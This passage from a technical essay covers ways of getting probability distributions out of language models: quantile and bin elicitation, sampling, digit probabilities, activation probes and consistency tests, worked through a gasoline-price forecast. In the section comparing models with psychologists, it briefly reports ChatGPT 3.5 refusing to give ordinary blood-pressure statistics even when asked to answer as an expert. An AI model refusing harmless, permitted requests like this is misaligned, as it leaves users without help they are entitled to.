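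A named distribution gives a probability for every price, however extreme, and a statistician can use it directly as the prior in a Bayesian analysis. But the choice of family limits its shape. A forecaster who expects $3.50 if a pipeline reopens and $4.50 if it stays shut can't express this with a normal or lognormal distribution, which has only one peak.

Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OPENESTIMATE*, compared three ways of asking models for statistics unlikely to appear in any text, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. One prompt asked for the parameters of a normal, lognormal or beta distribution, another for five quantiles, and a third for a mean and standard deviation. The format made little difference to accuracy or calibration for the two models they tried, so a user can reasonably choose the one in which mistakes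 are easiest to catch.

### The quartile method

SHELF, the Sheffield framework, has a fixed order of questions for getting quantiles from an expert. O'Hagan describes it in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, using as an example a 2014 workshop in which five experts estimated how many long-term illnesses people over 85 in the UK would have in 2035.

1. The expert writes down a lower bound L and an upper bound U, and should be very surprised by a value outside them. The facilitator then asks the expert to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside the range. An expert who would believe the report needs a wider range.
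2. The expert gives the median M, so that the value is equally likely to be above or below it.
3. The expert gives the lower quartile Q1, so that the value is equally likely to be below Q1 or between Q1 and M, and then does the same for the upper quartile Q3.
4. The facilitator challenges these judgments, the expert revises them, and software fits a curve to the median and quartiles.

Elicitors ask for the lower and upper extremes (L and U) first because an expert who started with a best guess would anchor on it and give too narrow a range. When the expert then gives a median, L and U can both act as anchors, and their effects should roughly cancel. Some elicitors leave the median until last for the same reason.

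SHELF doesn't attach a probability to L and U, and the software uses them at most to limit the range of the fitted curve. O'Hagan doubts that people can tell a 95% bound from a 99% one. He asked course participants to imagine driving a taxi passenger to Heathrow airport, a trip that takes 33 minutes in usual traffic. Some were first asked for a time they were 95% sure the trip wouldn't exceed, and others for a time they were "almost sure" it wouldn't. Both groups gave about 90 minutes on average. The sample was small, but the result is a reason to prefer quartiles, which only require people to judge that two ranges are equally likely. Cooke's method, in contrast, usually asks for the median and a 95% range.

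SHELF also permits the roulette method but recommends against it, partly because of partition dependence. When O'Hagan asked participants how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics, they gave a 7.7% probability to fewer than 60 when the form listed that range as one category, and a total of 10.4% when the form split it in two.

According to the SHELF website, the method needs only trivial changes for a single expert, so a researcher could ask a model the same questions in successive turns of one session. A model computes each number from all the text before it, including its earlier answers, so the order of the questions could matter, as it does for people. To test this, the researcher could ask for the median first in half of the sessions and last in the other half, then compare the distance between the 5% and 95% quantiles across the two halves.

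### People's intervals are too narrow

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv write in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that people's 90% intervals typically contain the true value about half the time. In their first experiment, they asked students at a Californian university and information technology professionals about both the university and the IT industry. Experts' intervals had midpoints closer to the truth but were also narrower, so they contained the true value about as often as non-experts' intervals did.

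The width of the intervals depends on how the question is asked. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) recounts an experiment by psychologists Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman. They asked some people for a single 80% interval and others for two separate bounds, one that the value had a 90% chance of being above and one that it had a 90% chance of being below. The two bounds leave out 10% on each side, so both methods should produce the same interval. But the single intervals contained the true value only 39% of the time, compared with 57% for the intervals made from two bounds. Soll and Klayman suggested that people draw on more evidence when they consider each bound separately.

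People don't seem to believe their own intervals either. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes a study by Teigen and Jørgensen in which people gave 90% intervals for quantities such as the population of Spain. When asked afterwards how often those intervals would contain the true value, they gave much lower figures, such as 50%. This suggests asking the expert for a realistic range first, and then for how likely it is to be right. The Overcoming Bias blog post *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a study in which experts did this, and the resulting 80% intervals contained the true value 68% of the time. In a doctoral dissertation, Haran found that intervals calculated from bin probabilities contained the true value more often than either 90% intervals or separate 5% and 95% quantiles, which is an advantage of bins to weigh against partition dependence.

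A researcher could ask a model in one session for a price that gasoline has a 95% chance of exceeding, and in another for a price that it has a 95% chance of staying below. In a third session, the researcher could ask how likely the price is to fall between those two values. The first two answers imply 90%, so if the model says 60%, its answers conflict, and the evidence from humans suggests taking the lower figure more seriously. That evidence may not fully carry over to models, although Selby and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models also understate their uncertainty.

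### Fitting a curve to five quantiles

The model's five quantiles for the gasoline price are not quite symmetric in dollars. The 95% quantile is 48 cents above the median, and the 5% quantile is 42 cents below it. In logarithms the distances are 0.116 and 0.113, which is close enough to symmetry to try a lognormal distribution. Its quantile at level τ is

q(τ) = m · exp(σ · z(τ)),

where m is the median and z(τ) is the corresponding quantile of the standard normal distribution, which is 0.674 for τ = 0.75 and 1.645 for τ = 0.95. The outer quantiles give σ = ln(4.40/3.50)/(2 × 1.645) = 0.070, and the quartiles give σ = ln(4.12/3.75)/(2 × 0.674) = 0.070. If the outer quantiles had given a much larger σ than the quartiles, the distribution would have had heavier tails than a lognormal. With m = $3.92 and σ = 0.07, the fitted quantiles are $3.49, $3.74, $3.92, $4.11 and $4.40, all within about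 a cent of the model's answers.

Other curves fit nearly as well. The table compares the lognormal with a normal distribution and with Student's t distribution, which is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails. These tails get lighter as its degrees-of-freedom parameter increases. The payouts are for the delivery firm's $3,000 price cap and, in the last column, for a similar cap that starts at $5.00.

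| Fitted curve | Largest error in a quantile | Chance above $4.25 | Chance above $5.00 | Expected payout, cap at $4.25 | Expected payout, cap at $5.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean $3.93, standard deviation 27.5 cents | 2 cents | 12% | 0.005% | $1,700 | $0.30 |
| Lognormal, median $3.92, σ = 0.07 | 1 cent | 12% | 0.025% | $1,900 | $2 |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom, median $3.92, scale 23.5 cents | 5 cents | 11% | 0.29% | $2,100 | $90 |

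The firm should reject the $4.25 cap whichever of the three curves it uses. That price lies between two of the stated quantiles, so the curves can't differ much there. At $5.00 the chances differ by a factor of about 60 and the payouts by a factor of about 300, and the model's answers contain almost no information about which curve is right. A firm interested in prices above $5.00 should ask the model about them directly.

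The quantiles agree well with the earlier bin answers of 10%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 15%. Interpolating in those bins gives a median of $3.93 and quartiles of $3.75 and $4.12, the same quartiles the model stated. The fitted lognormal puts 11%, 22%, 29%, 22% and 16% in the five bins. The quantiles also give information about the open top bin. The firm's decision had depended on whether that bin ended at $4.40 or $5.00. Spreading its 15% evenly up to $5.00 would put 11% above $4.40, but the model's 95% quantile implies only 5%.

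### How forecasting bots complete the distribution

In Metaculus forecasting tournaments, a bot forecasts a continuous question by submitting 201 CDF values. If the question covers prices from $2 to $6, these values are for prices 2 cents apart. The bot can ask its language model for a few percentiles instead of all 201 probabilities, treat each percentile as a point on the CDF, draw a rising curve through the points, and read off the rest. Metaculus reports that GreeneiBot2, the winner of the spring 2026 tournament, builds its CDFs from percentiles and "spikes". The best open-source bot, nostreambot, smooths its CDFs with PCHIP (piecewise cubic Hermite interpolating polynomial).

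PCHIP first sets the slope of the curve at each point by averaging the slopes of the straight lines on either side, in a way that keeps the result close to the smaller slope. It then joins neighbouring points with cubic curves that have those slopes. If the points rise from left to right, so does the curve, which an ordinary cubic spline doesn't guarantee. With the five gasoline quantiles and an endpoint of 100% at $6.00, an ordinary spline would rise above 100% between $4.40 and $6.00. Ties need separate treatment, because a model that gives the same number for several percentiles has put a block of probability on that number, which makes the CDF jump there. The spikes are presumably for these jumps.

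The method of interpolation matters little between the stated quantiles but can matter a lot beyond them. The last stated point in the gasoline forecast is 95% at $4.40, and suppose the bot's software sets the CDF to 100% at the top of the range, $6.00. A straight line between those points puts 3.1% of the probability above $5.00, and PCHIP puts 1.6% there, compared with 0.025% for the lognormal. The expected payout of the $4.25 cap rises to $5,600 with the straight line and $3,600 with PCHIP. In either case the firm would now buy the cap, although the model's five numbers are unchanged and the extra probability comes from the range chosen for the question.

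Software can instead attach a separate curve for the tail. The R package *distfromq* (2024) uses a smooth rising curve between the quantiles and a distribution family such as the normal outside them. A normal tail through the 75% and 95% quantiles puts 0.01% of the probability above $5.00. Foster's *Distribution free multi horizon forecasting and vending system*, which covers product forecasts at Amazon, uses straight lines between the quantiles and exponential tails outside them. An exponential tail through the same two quantiles would put 0.16% above $5.00. Another option is to ask the model for its 99% quantile. If the answer is $4.61, no interpolation method can put more than 1% above that price.

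### Errors and how to spot them

Some errors make an answer impossible, so a program can reject it automatically. Others produce a perfectly valid distribution for the wrong quantity.

| Error | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Quantiles out of order | A 25% quantile of $3.95 and a median of $3.92 | The CDF falls from 50% to 25%, so the range between the two prices has a probability of −25% |
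| Impossible values | A normal distribution for daily rainfall with a mean of 2 mm and a standard deviation of 3 mm | Negative rainfall has a probability of 25% |
| Wrong units | A median of 392, or of 1.04 | The numbers are in cents or in dollars per litre, and don't match the latest price in dollars per gallon |
| Parameter on the wrong scale | A lognormal distribution with μ = 3.92 | The median is exp(3.92), or about $50 a gallon |
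| Variation between individuals | A standard deviation of 57 cents for the national average | The spread is about right for one randomly chosen station |

Renda and colleagues use their prompts to warn models about several of these errors. For a lognormal distribution with a median of $30, μ must be ln(30), or about 3.4. If the model gives 30 instead, the median becomes exp(30), which is more than 10 trillion dollars. They tell the model to convert its parameters back to ordinary units and check that the results match its expectations. They also warn that when amounts are in millions of dollars, $3.5 million should be written as 3.5, not 3,500,000. They left the small model Llama 3.1 8B out of their main analysis because it misread units, which made its average error orders of magnitude larger than those of the other models.

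In a lognormal forecast, a wrong σ is harder to notice than a wrong μ. Suppose a model correctly gives μ = 1.366 for gasoline but reports σ as 0.27, its standard deviation in dollars. The median is $3.92, as it should be, but the central 90% interval runs from $2.51 to $6.11, which a reader might take for an unusually cautious forecast. A similar error can occur with the normal distribution, because textbooks usually write its second parameter as the variance, while the statistical language Stan uses the standard deviation. If a model means a standard deviation of 27 cents but writes the variance, 0.073, a program that expects a standard deviation will make the forecast nearly four times too narrow. Quantiles avoid both problems because they are in the same units as the outcome. A prompt that asks for parameters should therefore also ask for the median and the 5% and 95% quantiles, so that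 a program can compare them with the parameters.

A model's numbers may all look plausible even when it confuses uncertainty about an average with variation between individuals. *OPENESTIMATE* uses three prompts, each with an instruction to describe uncertainty about the population figure rather than differences between individuals. One can detect the confusion by asking for the average price across stations in one session and the price at a randomly chosen station in another. The second distribution should be clearly wider. If both have the same spread, the model has probably misinterpreted one of the questions.

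### Comparing models with psychologists

Selby and colleagues compared models with six psychologists. The psychologists had filled in histograms, while the models answered similarly worded questions by naming a distribution family and its parameters. Different prompts asked the models to answer as an expert, a conference of experts or a person with no relevant knowledge, with or without an instruction to follow SHELF. The temperature was zero, so repeated answers were mostly the same.

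For effect sizes, measured in standard deviations, most models centred their distributions on 0.2 to 0.25, while GPT-4 centred its distribution on about 0.5. Mistral 7B always gave a t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which is nearly normal, and Llama 70B always gave one with 5, which has heavier tails. Some other models gave heavier tails when the prompt mentioned experts or SHELF. For correlations, GPT-4 gave a symmetric distribution with one peak, while the other models gave "bathtub" distributions, which put most of the probability near the two ends of the range.

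The comparison is weak evidence about accuracy, since there were only six experts and no correct answers to score anyone against. The bathtub shapes are a clearer failure, because it is hard to see why a typical correlation in psychology should be close to either zero or one. A beta distribution has this shape whenever both parameters are below 1, so a model that chose small parameters to express uncertainty could have produced it by accident. If the prompt had also asked for quartiles, the mismatch might have been visible.

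In a second experiment, the models gave beta distributions for 25 made-up tasks about proportions. Selby and colleagues measured confidence by the sum of the two parameters, α + β, which is roughly the number of observations that would provide as much information as the distribution. Beta(3, 7) and Beta(300, 700) both have a mean of 30%, but their standard deviations are 14 and 1.4 percentage points. The Llama models were generally cautious and the GPT models more confident. Mistral 7B sometimes gave values of α of 1,000 or more, which implies certainty that hardly any expert could justify.

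The third experiment did have correct answers. The language models gave distributions for December temperature and rainfall in 25 cities, and Selby and colleagues counted how many days of real data a simple statistical model needed to predict the weather with lower squared error. In many cases it needed only two days, the minimum for calculating a standard deviation. The language models did slightly better for large cities. In an earlier version of the study, Selby and colleagues attributed the poor results to priors that were both inaccurate and overconfident.

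A bad prior does less harm when there are plenty of data. Selby and colleagues asked GPT-4o for priors for a statistical model of teachers' job satisfaction, based on a large international survey. Replacing the software's default priors with these hardly changed the typical prediction error, from 2.337 to 2.327, but narrowed the interval for the main coefficient from 0.40–1.07 to 0.38–0.85. The confidence of GPT-4o's priors therefore affected the reported uncertainty far more than the predictions, and the narrower interval should be treated as better evidence only if that confidence was justified.

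The format can also determine whether a model answers at all. Selby and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 for the mean and standard deviation of blood pressure in people with various health conditions, and it refused, even when told to imagine being an expert. When they asked for a prior distribution in Stan code for the blood pressure of a randomly selected person, it gave a normal distribution with mean 120 and standard deviation 10. In another session, they told it to follow SHELF, and it invented a conversation with a weather expert who supplied temperatures for Kaiserslautern, Germany. The invented expert's numbers came from the same model, so they could not replace the second opinion that a real SHELF workshop provides.

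## Recovering a distribution from samples, token probabilities or activations

The other three readouts use repeated answers, token probabilities or activations. Unlike bins, quantiles and named distributions, they don't require the model to write down its own uncertainty.

Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues (2024) started much of this work with *LLM Processes*, which built on an earlier method for time series. They gave six open models, including Llama-2 and Mixtral, a list of data points, sometimes with a description in words, and had each model continue the list with the value at a new point. Repeating this 50 times gave a median and a 95% interval. On 10 of 12 test functions, Mixtral's distributions gave the true values a higher probability than those of a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for fitting curves with uncertainty. Describing two numbers in the prompt as temperatures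 in Montreal in January moved about half of the forecast distribution below zero.

### How many answers, and at what temperature

Suppose a model's single-price answers follow the lognormal distribution fitted earlier, with a median of $3.92 and σ = 0.07. The standard error of a quantile estimated from n answers is about

√(τ(1 − τ)/n) / f(q),

where τ is the level of the quantile and f(q) is the density there. The density is low in the tails, so quantiles far from the median need many more answers.

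| Quantile | Price | Standard error, 50 answers | Standard error, 1,000 answers | Answers needed for a standard error of 2 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $3.92 | 5 cents | 1 cent | 300 |
| 95% | $4.40 | 9 cents | 2 cents | 1,100 |
| 99% | $4.61 | 17 cents | 4 cents | 3,600 |

The 17 cents is a rough figure, because there is a 60% chance that none of the 50 answers is above the 99% quantile. Only one answer in 4,000 would be above $5.00, so sampling is impractical for a price cap that starts there.

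Temperature changes the spread of the answers. If the model chose the whole price in one step, a temperature of T would turn a normal distribution with standard deviation σ into one with standard deviation σ√T. A spread of 27.5 cents at T = 1 would become 19 cents at T = 0.5 and 39 cents at T = 2. But a model that writes one digit at a time applies the temperature to each digit separately. If "3" has a probability of 60% as the first digit and "4" has 40%, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the chance of a price below $4.00 to 69%. The same change would raise it to only 64% if it applied to the whole normal distribution.

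At a temperature of zero, the model always writes the most likely next digit, which may not lead to the most likely price. Suppose the first digit has a 60% probability of being "3" and a 40% probability of being "4". If "9" has a probability of 45% after "3." and "0" has 70% after "4.", the model will write "3.9", even though prices from $3.90 to $3.99 have a total probability of 27% and prices from $4.00 to $4.09 have 28%.

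Another common setting, top-p, removes unlikely tokens before each draw. With top-p at 0.95, the software keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 95% probability. If the first digit is "3" with a probability of 60%, "4" with 39.5% and "5" with 0.5%, the model can never answer with a price of $5.00 or more. Requeima and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.5 to 1 and top-p from 0.5 to 1, and found that the error of the median hardly changed, but they didn't compare the spread. They used 1 for both settings when computing probabilities because this is closest to the model's own distribution, although it sometimes produced extreme values.

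### Frequent answers and confident beliefs

A model can give the same answer every time even when it is very unsure. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight models to answer 1 with a given probability and 0 otherwise, using 100 separate calls for each probability. The models answered 0 nearly every time when the requested probability of a 1 was 49%, and switched to 1 when it was above 50%. Raising the temperature of Gemini 2.5 Pro to 2, the highest its interface allowed, made essentially no difference.

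The models often worked out the right probability but failed to act on it. One prompt described a genetics task in which the best policy was to choose gene A 40% of the time. All five models given this task reached that conclusion in their reasoning but almost never chose A.

Asking for ten answers in one call brought the average frequency closer to the target, but the answers were too regular. If each answer has a 15% chance of being a 1, ten independent draws should include exactly one 1 in 35% of calls. Most models produced exactly one far more often, while Qwen 3 produced none in 98.8% of calls. A prompt for ten possible gasoline prices would probably have the same problem. The prices might cover a sensible range, but they would not be independent draws, so the standard errors above would not apply.

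These results are a serious problem for reading answer frequencies as beliefs. A model that gives gasoline a 51% chance of exceeding $4.00 and one that gives it a 95% chance might both answer "above" in all 100 sessions. The frequency would show which side of 50% the probability is on, but not how far it is from 50%. If the prompt asks for a best guess, giving the same answer every time is not a mistake.

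*Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) looked for the source of the failure in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. For five of six families of distributions, the model correctly named the family and parameters given in the prompt at least 90% of the time. Yet for a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, it gave the token for heads a probability of 68%. The error is therefore already in the token probabilities, before the software draws a token. Tuning the temperature for each distribution against the correct answer removed only 19% of the error.

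Arabi and colleagues measured error by total variation distance and subtracted the distance that a perfect sampler would have by chance. This correction matters in small experiments. If a model stated the five bin probabilities of the gasoline example and then sampled from them perfectly, the bin frequencies in 100 draws would still differ from the stated probabilities by about 0.08 on average.

Training can reduce the mismatch. Arabi and colleagues rewarded the model for outcomes it had produced too rarely and penalised those it had produced too often, which removed 36% of the error on families of distributions it had not trained on. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models to produce random numbers from named distributions and compared 1,000 draws per prompt with the target. The typical error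 on new distributions fell by a factor of two to four, although some models got worse at arithmetic. In both studies the prompt usually specified the distribution. Neither study tested whether a model trained in this way would also show the right spread in repeated forecasts of an unknown price.

Sampling makes more sense when a model continues a series of numbers, as in *LLM Processes*, than when it answers a question. Pretraining rewards a model for matching how often each continuation occurs in text, whereas later training rewards good individual answers. Arabi and colleagues cite two studies with evidence that later training moves a model's samples further from the distribution a prompt specifies.

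### Multiplying the probabilities of digits

With an open model, software can compute the distribution of answers without drawing any, by multiplying the conditional probabilities of the digits. Suppose the prompt asks for dollars with two decimals, "3" has a probability of 0.60, a decimal point is certain to follow, and "9" has a probability of 0.45 after "3.". Then

P($3.90 to $3.99) = 0.60 × 1 × 0.45 = 0.27.

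The next digit divides the 0.27 probability of "3.9" further. If "5" has a probability of 0.40 after "3.9", then $3.95 gets 0.27 × 0.40, or about 11%. Requeima and colleagues turn these probabilities into a density by dividing each one by the width of its range. The range for "3.9" is $0.10 wide, so its density is 2.7 per dollar. Computing the probabilities of all 200 prices from $3.00 to $4.99 takes only 25 sets of next-token probabilities, one for each possible beginning of the answer. In one of their tests with Llama-2-7B, computing the probability of the true value at 40 points took 1 second, while drawing 50 samples at each point took 81 seconds.

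Calculating the distribution from the digit probabilities removes the sampling error, but the result is still the distribution of the model's answers at a temperature of 1. If the model would write the same best guess every time, that distribution will be a narrow spike. When a model reasons before it answers, the digit probabilities also depend on the reasoning. Once the reasoning reaches an answer such as $3.92, each digit of that answer has a probability close to 1, so the researcher has to generate many reasoning traces and average the distributions that follow them.

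People's habits in writing numbers also distort the result. In the fitted lognormal distribution, 61% of the probability is below $4.00 but only 14% is between $3.90 and $3.99, so "9" should have a probability of about 0.23 after "3.". The example's 0.45 could come from a forecast that the price will be just under $4.00, or from the many prices in the training text that end in 95 or 99. Yang and Zhang note that models asked for a number from 1 to 100 give 37, 42 and 73 too often.

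*When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) separates such preferences into preferences among leading digits and preferences among numbers with the same leading digit. Adjusting a leading digit's probability can't correct a preference for 17 over 15, or for $3.99 over $3.92, because both numbers' probabilities change by the same factor. Wider bins average out a preference for particular endings, but not a preference for one first digit.

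It can also be unclear whether a number is complete. "3.9" may be the beginning of 3.92, or it may be the whole answer, in which case it probably means anything from $3.85 to $3.95. Without a decimal point, "12" could be the beginning of 120 or 1,200. Requeima and colleagues put an end marker after every number in the prompt, so the marker's probability gives the chance that the number ends there. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the right probability for each range. As a check, they drew 1,000 samples at each point, and the resulting distribution looked similar to the one from token probabilities.

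The calculation also depends on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Llama-2's tokenizer makes every digit a separate token. Another might split 3.92 into "3", "." and "92", so that the probability of $3.90 to $3.99 is the sum over ten tokens, from "90" to "99". A vendor that reports only the most likely tokens may omit some of these, which matters most in the tails. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) builds intervals from the most likely first tokens of whole-number answers.

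Units also affect accuracy. When Requeima and colleagues rescaled the same data from [0, 1] to [−1,000, 1,000], Llama-2-7B's scale-adjusted error on one function rose from 0.065 to 0.084. They still generally kept data in the original units, since a model may have learned something about prices near 4 dollars that it can't apply to rescaled numbers.

### Combining token probabilities with a statistical model

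Biggs and Willis (2026), in *LLM Flow Processes for Text-Conditioned Regression*, use token probabilities as one of two sources. When a model predicted a long series one value at a time, with each prediction added to the prompt, some series diverged by the 96th point and most by the 256th. Predicting each point separately avoided this, but could produce distributions that were too wide.

Their remedy is to multiply the language model's density by that of a separate model trained on artificial curves, then rescale the product to total 100%. For two normal distributions with the same mean, this gives a standard deviation of 1/√(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²). For example, if a language model's gasoline forecast has a standard deviation of 40 cents and a statistical forecast has one of 20 cents, the combined forecast has one of about 18 cents. Multiplication treats the two forecasts as independent evidence.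 If both come mainly from the same price history, it counts that history twice and makes the combined forecast too narrow. Biggs and Willis acknowledge this risk.

They tested the method with Qwen-3.6-27B and scored it with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better. On atmospheric carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa, the combination scored 0.56, compared with 0.62 for the language model predicting each point separately, 0.74 for the statistical model and 1.52 for the language model predicting one value after another. On an artificial series with a sudden jump mentioned in the prompt, predicting one value after another was almost perfect, scoring 0.01, while the combination scored 0.08. The combination's advantage on the carbon dioxide data is small and comes from a single series. The best method probably depends on how much of the answer is in the prompt.

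### Predicting the model's answers from its activations

Piskorz and colleagues tried to predict the distribution of a model's answers before the model had written any digits. Their artificial data came from seven kinds of function, including sine waves and random noise. They added noise, varied the scale from 1 to 10,000, and extracted sequences of 3 to 40 numbers. Llama-2-7B predicted the next number in each sequence 100 times, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95. The largest training experiment used about 66,000 sequences, which required about 6.6 million answers.

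The predictor, or probe, is a small neural network with one hidden layer of 512 units. Its input is the activations of Llama's last eight layers at the end of the sequence, 32,768 numbers in all. One part of the probe estimates the answer's order of magnitude, and the other estimates the answer divided by that magnitude. Without this separation, training would mostly reduce the errors on the largest numbers.

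The researchers trained the probe to predict seven quantiles, from 2.5% to 97.5%, using the pinball loss. For a predicted quantile q at level τ and an answer y, the loss is τ(y − q) if y is above q and (1 − τ)(q − y) if it is below. At the 95% level, an answer 10 cents above q gives a loss of 9.5 cents, and one 10 cents below gives a loss of 0.5 cents. The average loss is smallest when 5% of the answers lie above q, which makes q the 95% quantile.

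The probe found the right order of magnitude more than 90% of the time. On the data between −1 and 1, its mean squared error was 0.006 for both the mean and the median of Llama's answers. Using the average of the sequence gave an error of at least 0.035. The probe's error was 0.015 for Llama's answer at temperature zero. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that this answer is harder to predict because it depends on the digit-by-digit procedure as well as on the distribution. They got similar results with four other small models.

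The intervals were also accurate for new sequences of the same kind, but less so for unfamiliar data.

| Training data for the probe | Test data | Share of the model's answers inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial sequences | New artificial sequences | 90.5% to 91.3% |
| Sequences from 31 real datasets | New sequences from the same datasets | 88.5% |
| Sequences from four fifths of the real datasets | The remaining datasets | 82.1% |
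| Artificial sequences | Real datasets | 67.7% |

These figures measure how often the intervals contain Llama's own answers, not how often they contain the true next values. If Llama wrote $3.92 in nearly every session, a perfect probe would put the 5% and 95% quantiles close to $3.92, and the 90% interval would be perfect by this measure even if the April price was $4.30.

Piskorz and colleagues compared only single predictions with the true values. The probe's predicted mean had a squared error of 0.0562, almost the same as the 0.0555 for the average of Llama's 100 answers. It was about as accurate as averaging 20 to 25 answers and took 0.034 seconds, while generating one answer took 1.59 seconds. This speed is useful to someone who makes many thousands of similar forecasts, but for one gasoline price, generating the answers needed to train the probe would take far more computation than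 asking the question a few thousand times. The probe also requires access to the activations and has to be retrained for each model.

### Training quantile outputs on real prices

A network can learn from observed outcomes instead of a model's answers, so that its quantiles predict the outcomes themselves. In *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context*, Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to predict the prices of Airbnb listings from their descriptions. They computed 99 quantiles for each listing from at least four prices observed at different times. The training set contained about 768,000 listings.

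An earlier design by Vedula and others added a separate output, or head, for each quantile, all connected to the same final activations. Zhu and colleagues instead added 99 special tokens to the end of the text, so that each quantile has its own activations and can draw on different parts of the description. They also put eight similar listings and their price quantiles into the prompt. The results for the version with 4 billion parameters were:

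| Method | Average error of the quantiles | CRPS skill | Width of the 90% interval, relative to the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate heads | 30.3% | 0.454 | 9.6% |
| Separate heads, with similar listings | 27.8% | 0.470 | 11.8% |
| Quantile tokens, with similar listings | 26.9% | 0.470 | 5.1% |

CRPS skill is the proportional improvement in the score over a baseline that gives every listing the distribution of all training prices. The similar listings account for all of the improvement in skill here, and the quantile tokens mainly narrow the intervals. On a smaller dataset of waiting times for answers on the programming site Stack Overflow, adding similar questions cut the average error from 267% to 99%, and quantile tokens reduced it to 84%.

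An interval whose width is only 5% of the median can't contain many prices if the predictions are typically off by about a quarter, though Zhu and colleagues count narrow intervals as an advantage. The intervals are probably this narrow because training minimises the difference between the predicted quantiles and each listing's own quantiles, which describe how much that listing's price varies over time. Suppose a listing's price always stays between $98 and $102, but the model can't distinguish an $80 listing from a $130 one. The method still rewards a narrow interval, even though a buyer who doesn't know the price needs a much wider one.

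Their comparison of training methods supports this reading. With the pinball loss, the width of the 95% intervals was about 150% of the median, compared with 3.6% for their preferred method. They call the wide intervals impractical, but the pinball loss gave better CRPS skill, at 0.53 against 0.47. The pinball version looks preferable for a decision that depends on the chance of a high price. Both methods need many past outcomes, and the national gasoline price provides only one a month, so a training set would have to include many other prices.

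### When to use each readout

Direct comparisons mostly favour stated distributions. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), which covers nine tasks, most general-purpose models came closer to human data when they stated the whole distribution than when they answered repeatedly as individuals. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B chose a destination for travellers leaving Indianapolis. At a temperature of 0.2 it chose Chicago O'Hare in all 300 calls, but when asked for a distribution it spread the probability over about 35 airports. Raising the temperature to 1 barely reduced the gap. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) finds that stated distributions capture the shape of a group's opinions but don't necessarily match the model's behaviour. Token probabilities do match its behaviour, though they are too concentrated.

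All three concern variation in a population, not uncertainty about one future price. The advantage may also require a capable model, because the small model that Arabi and colleagues tested listed probabilities that were as wrong as its samples. Still, the delivery firm should start with a stated distribution, which works with any chat model and lets the firm ask directly about prices above $4.25 or $5.00. It can repeat the request in several sessions to see how much the distribution changes.

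Sampling single answers repeatedly is the right way to study what a model will do, such as how often it would recommend buying the cap. It is also reasonable for forecasting when a model without chat training continues a price series. If that model is open and splits numbers into a few known tokens, its digit probabilities give the same distribution more precisely, especially in the tails. A probe is worth training only when someone needs the model's distribution for each of thousands of similar series. If thousands of past outcomes are also available, it makes more sense to train quantile outputs on them, because those outputs can correct the model's errors instead of reproducing them.

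## Testing whether the answers fit a single distribution

Suppose a model answers three questions about the April gasoline price in three separate sessions. It gives a 46% chance of a price above $4.00, a 25% chance of a price between $4.00 and $4.20, and a 15% chance of a price above $4.20. The last two should add up to the first, but they add up to 40%, so no single distribution fits all three answers. This test doesn't require the actual April price, so anyone can run it on the day of the forecast. It also works for outcomes that nobody will know for years.

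### Six rules for a forecast of a number

| Rule | Gasoline example | Can one form enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Complements total 100% | P(above $4.00) + P(at most $4.00) = 100% | Yes, by calculating one from the other |
| Bins add up to the range they cover | P($4.00 to $4.20) + P(above $4.20) = P(above $4.00) | Yes, by asking only for bins |
| The chance of exceeding a price never rises with the price | P(above $4.20) ≤ P(above $4.00) | Yes, by asking only for bins |
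| Bins and quantiles agree | With 60% at or below $4.00 and 85% at or below $4.20, the 75% quantile lies between those prices | Yes, by calculating quantiles from bins |
| Units make no difference | P(above $4.00 a gallon) = P(above $1.0567 a litre) | No, because the two questions belong on different forms |
| Joint probabilities add up to single ones | P(April and May both above $4.00) + P(April above, May not) = P(April above) | Only if the form covers both months |

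An answer format that enforces a rule hides whether the model would have broken it, so a test has to ask each question in a separate session. For example, if the model names a lognormal distribution, the probabilities calculated from it obey the first four rules whatever the parameters are.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested models on questions about future events from a forecasting benchmark. They used ten scenarios for each of three rules. The probabilities of an event and its complement should sum to 1, the probabilities for six nested thresholds should be in a consistent order, and two wordings of the same event should get the same probability. With a separate chat for each question, the three models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% chance that Russia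 would control at least 70% of the Donbass region at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%, although the second event implies the first. When all the questions were in one chat, Gemini broke the rules in 10% of the scenarios and Gemma-4-31B in one out of 30.

Filbry and colleagues counted every deviation, however small, as a violation, so their figures don't show how large the typical error was. They conclude that the models can apply the rules but don't use the same set of probabilities from one chat to the next.

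Researchers can cause violations themselves in two ways. The first is by rounding after converting units. A threshold of $4.00 a gallon rounds to $1.06 a litre, which is equivalent to $4.0125 a gallon. Under the narrow forecast from the beginning (a median of $4.00 and a standard deviation of 10 cents), this lowers the right probability from 50% to 45%. The second is by leaving the edge of a bin ambiguous. With prices rounded to the cent, "above $4.00" and "at least $4.00" differ by 4 percentage points under the same forecast, so researchers should state in every question which side of the edge a price of exactly $4.00 belongs on.

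### De Finetti's theorem and the size of the sure profit

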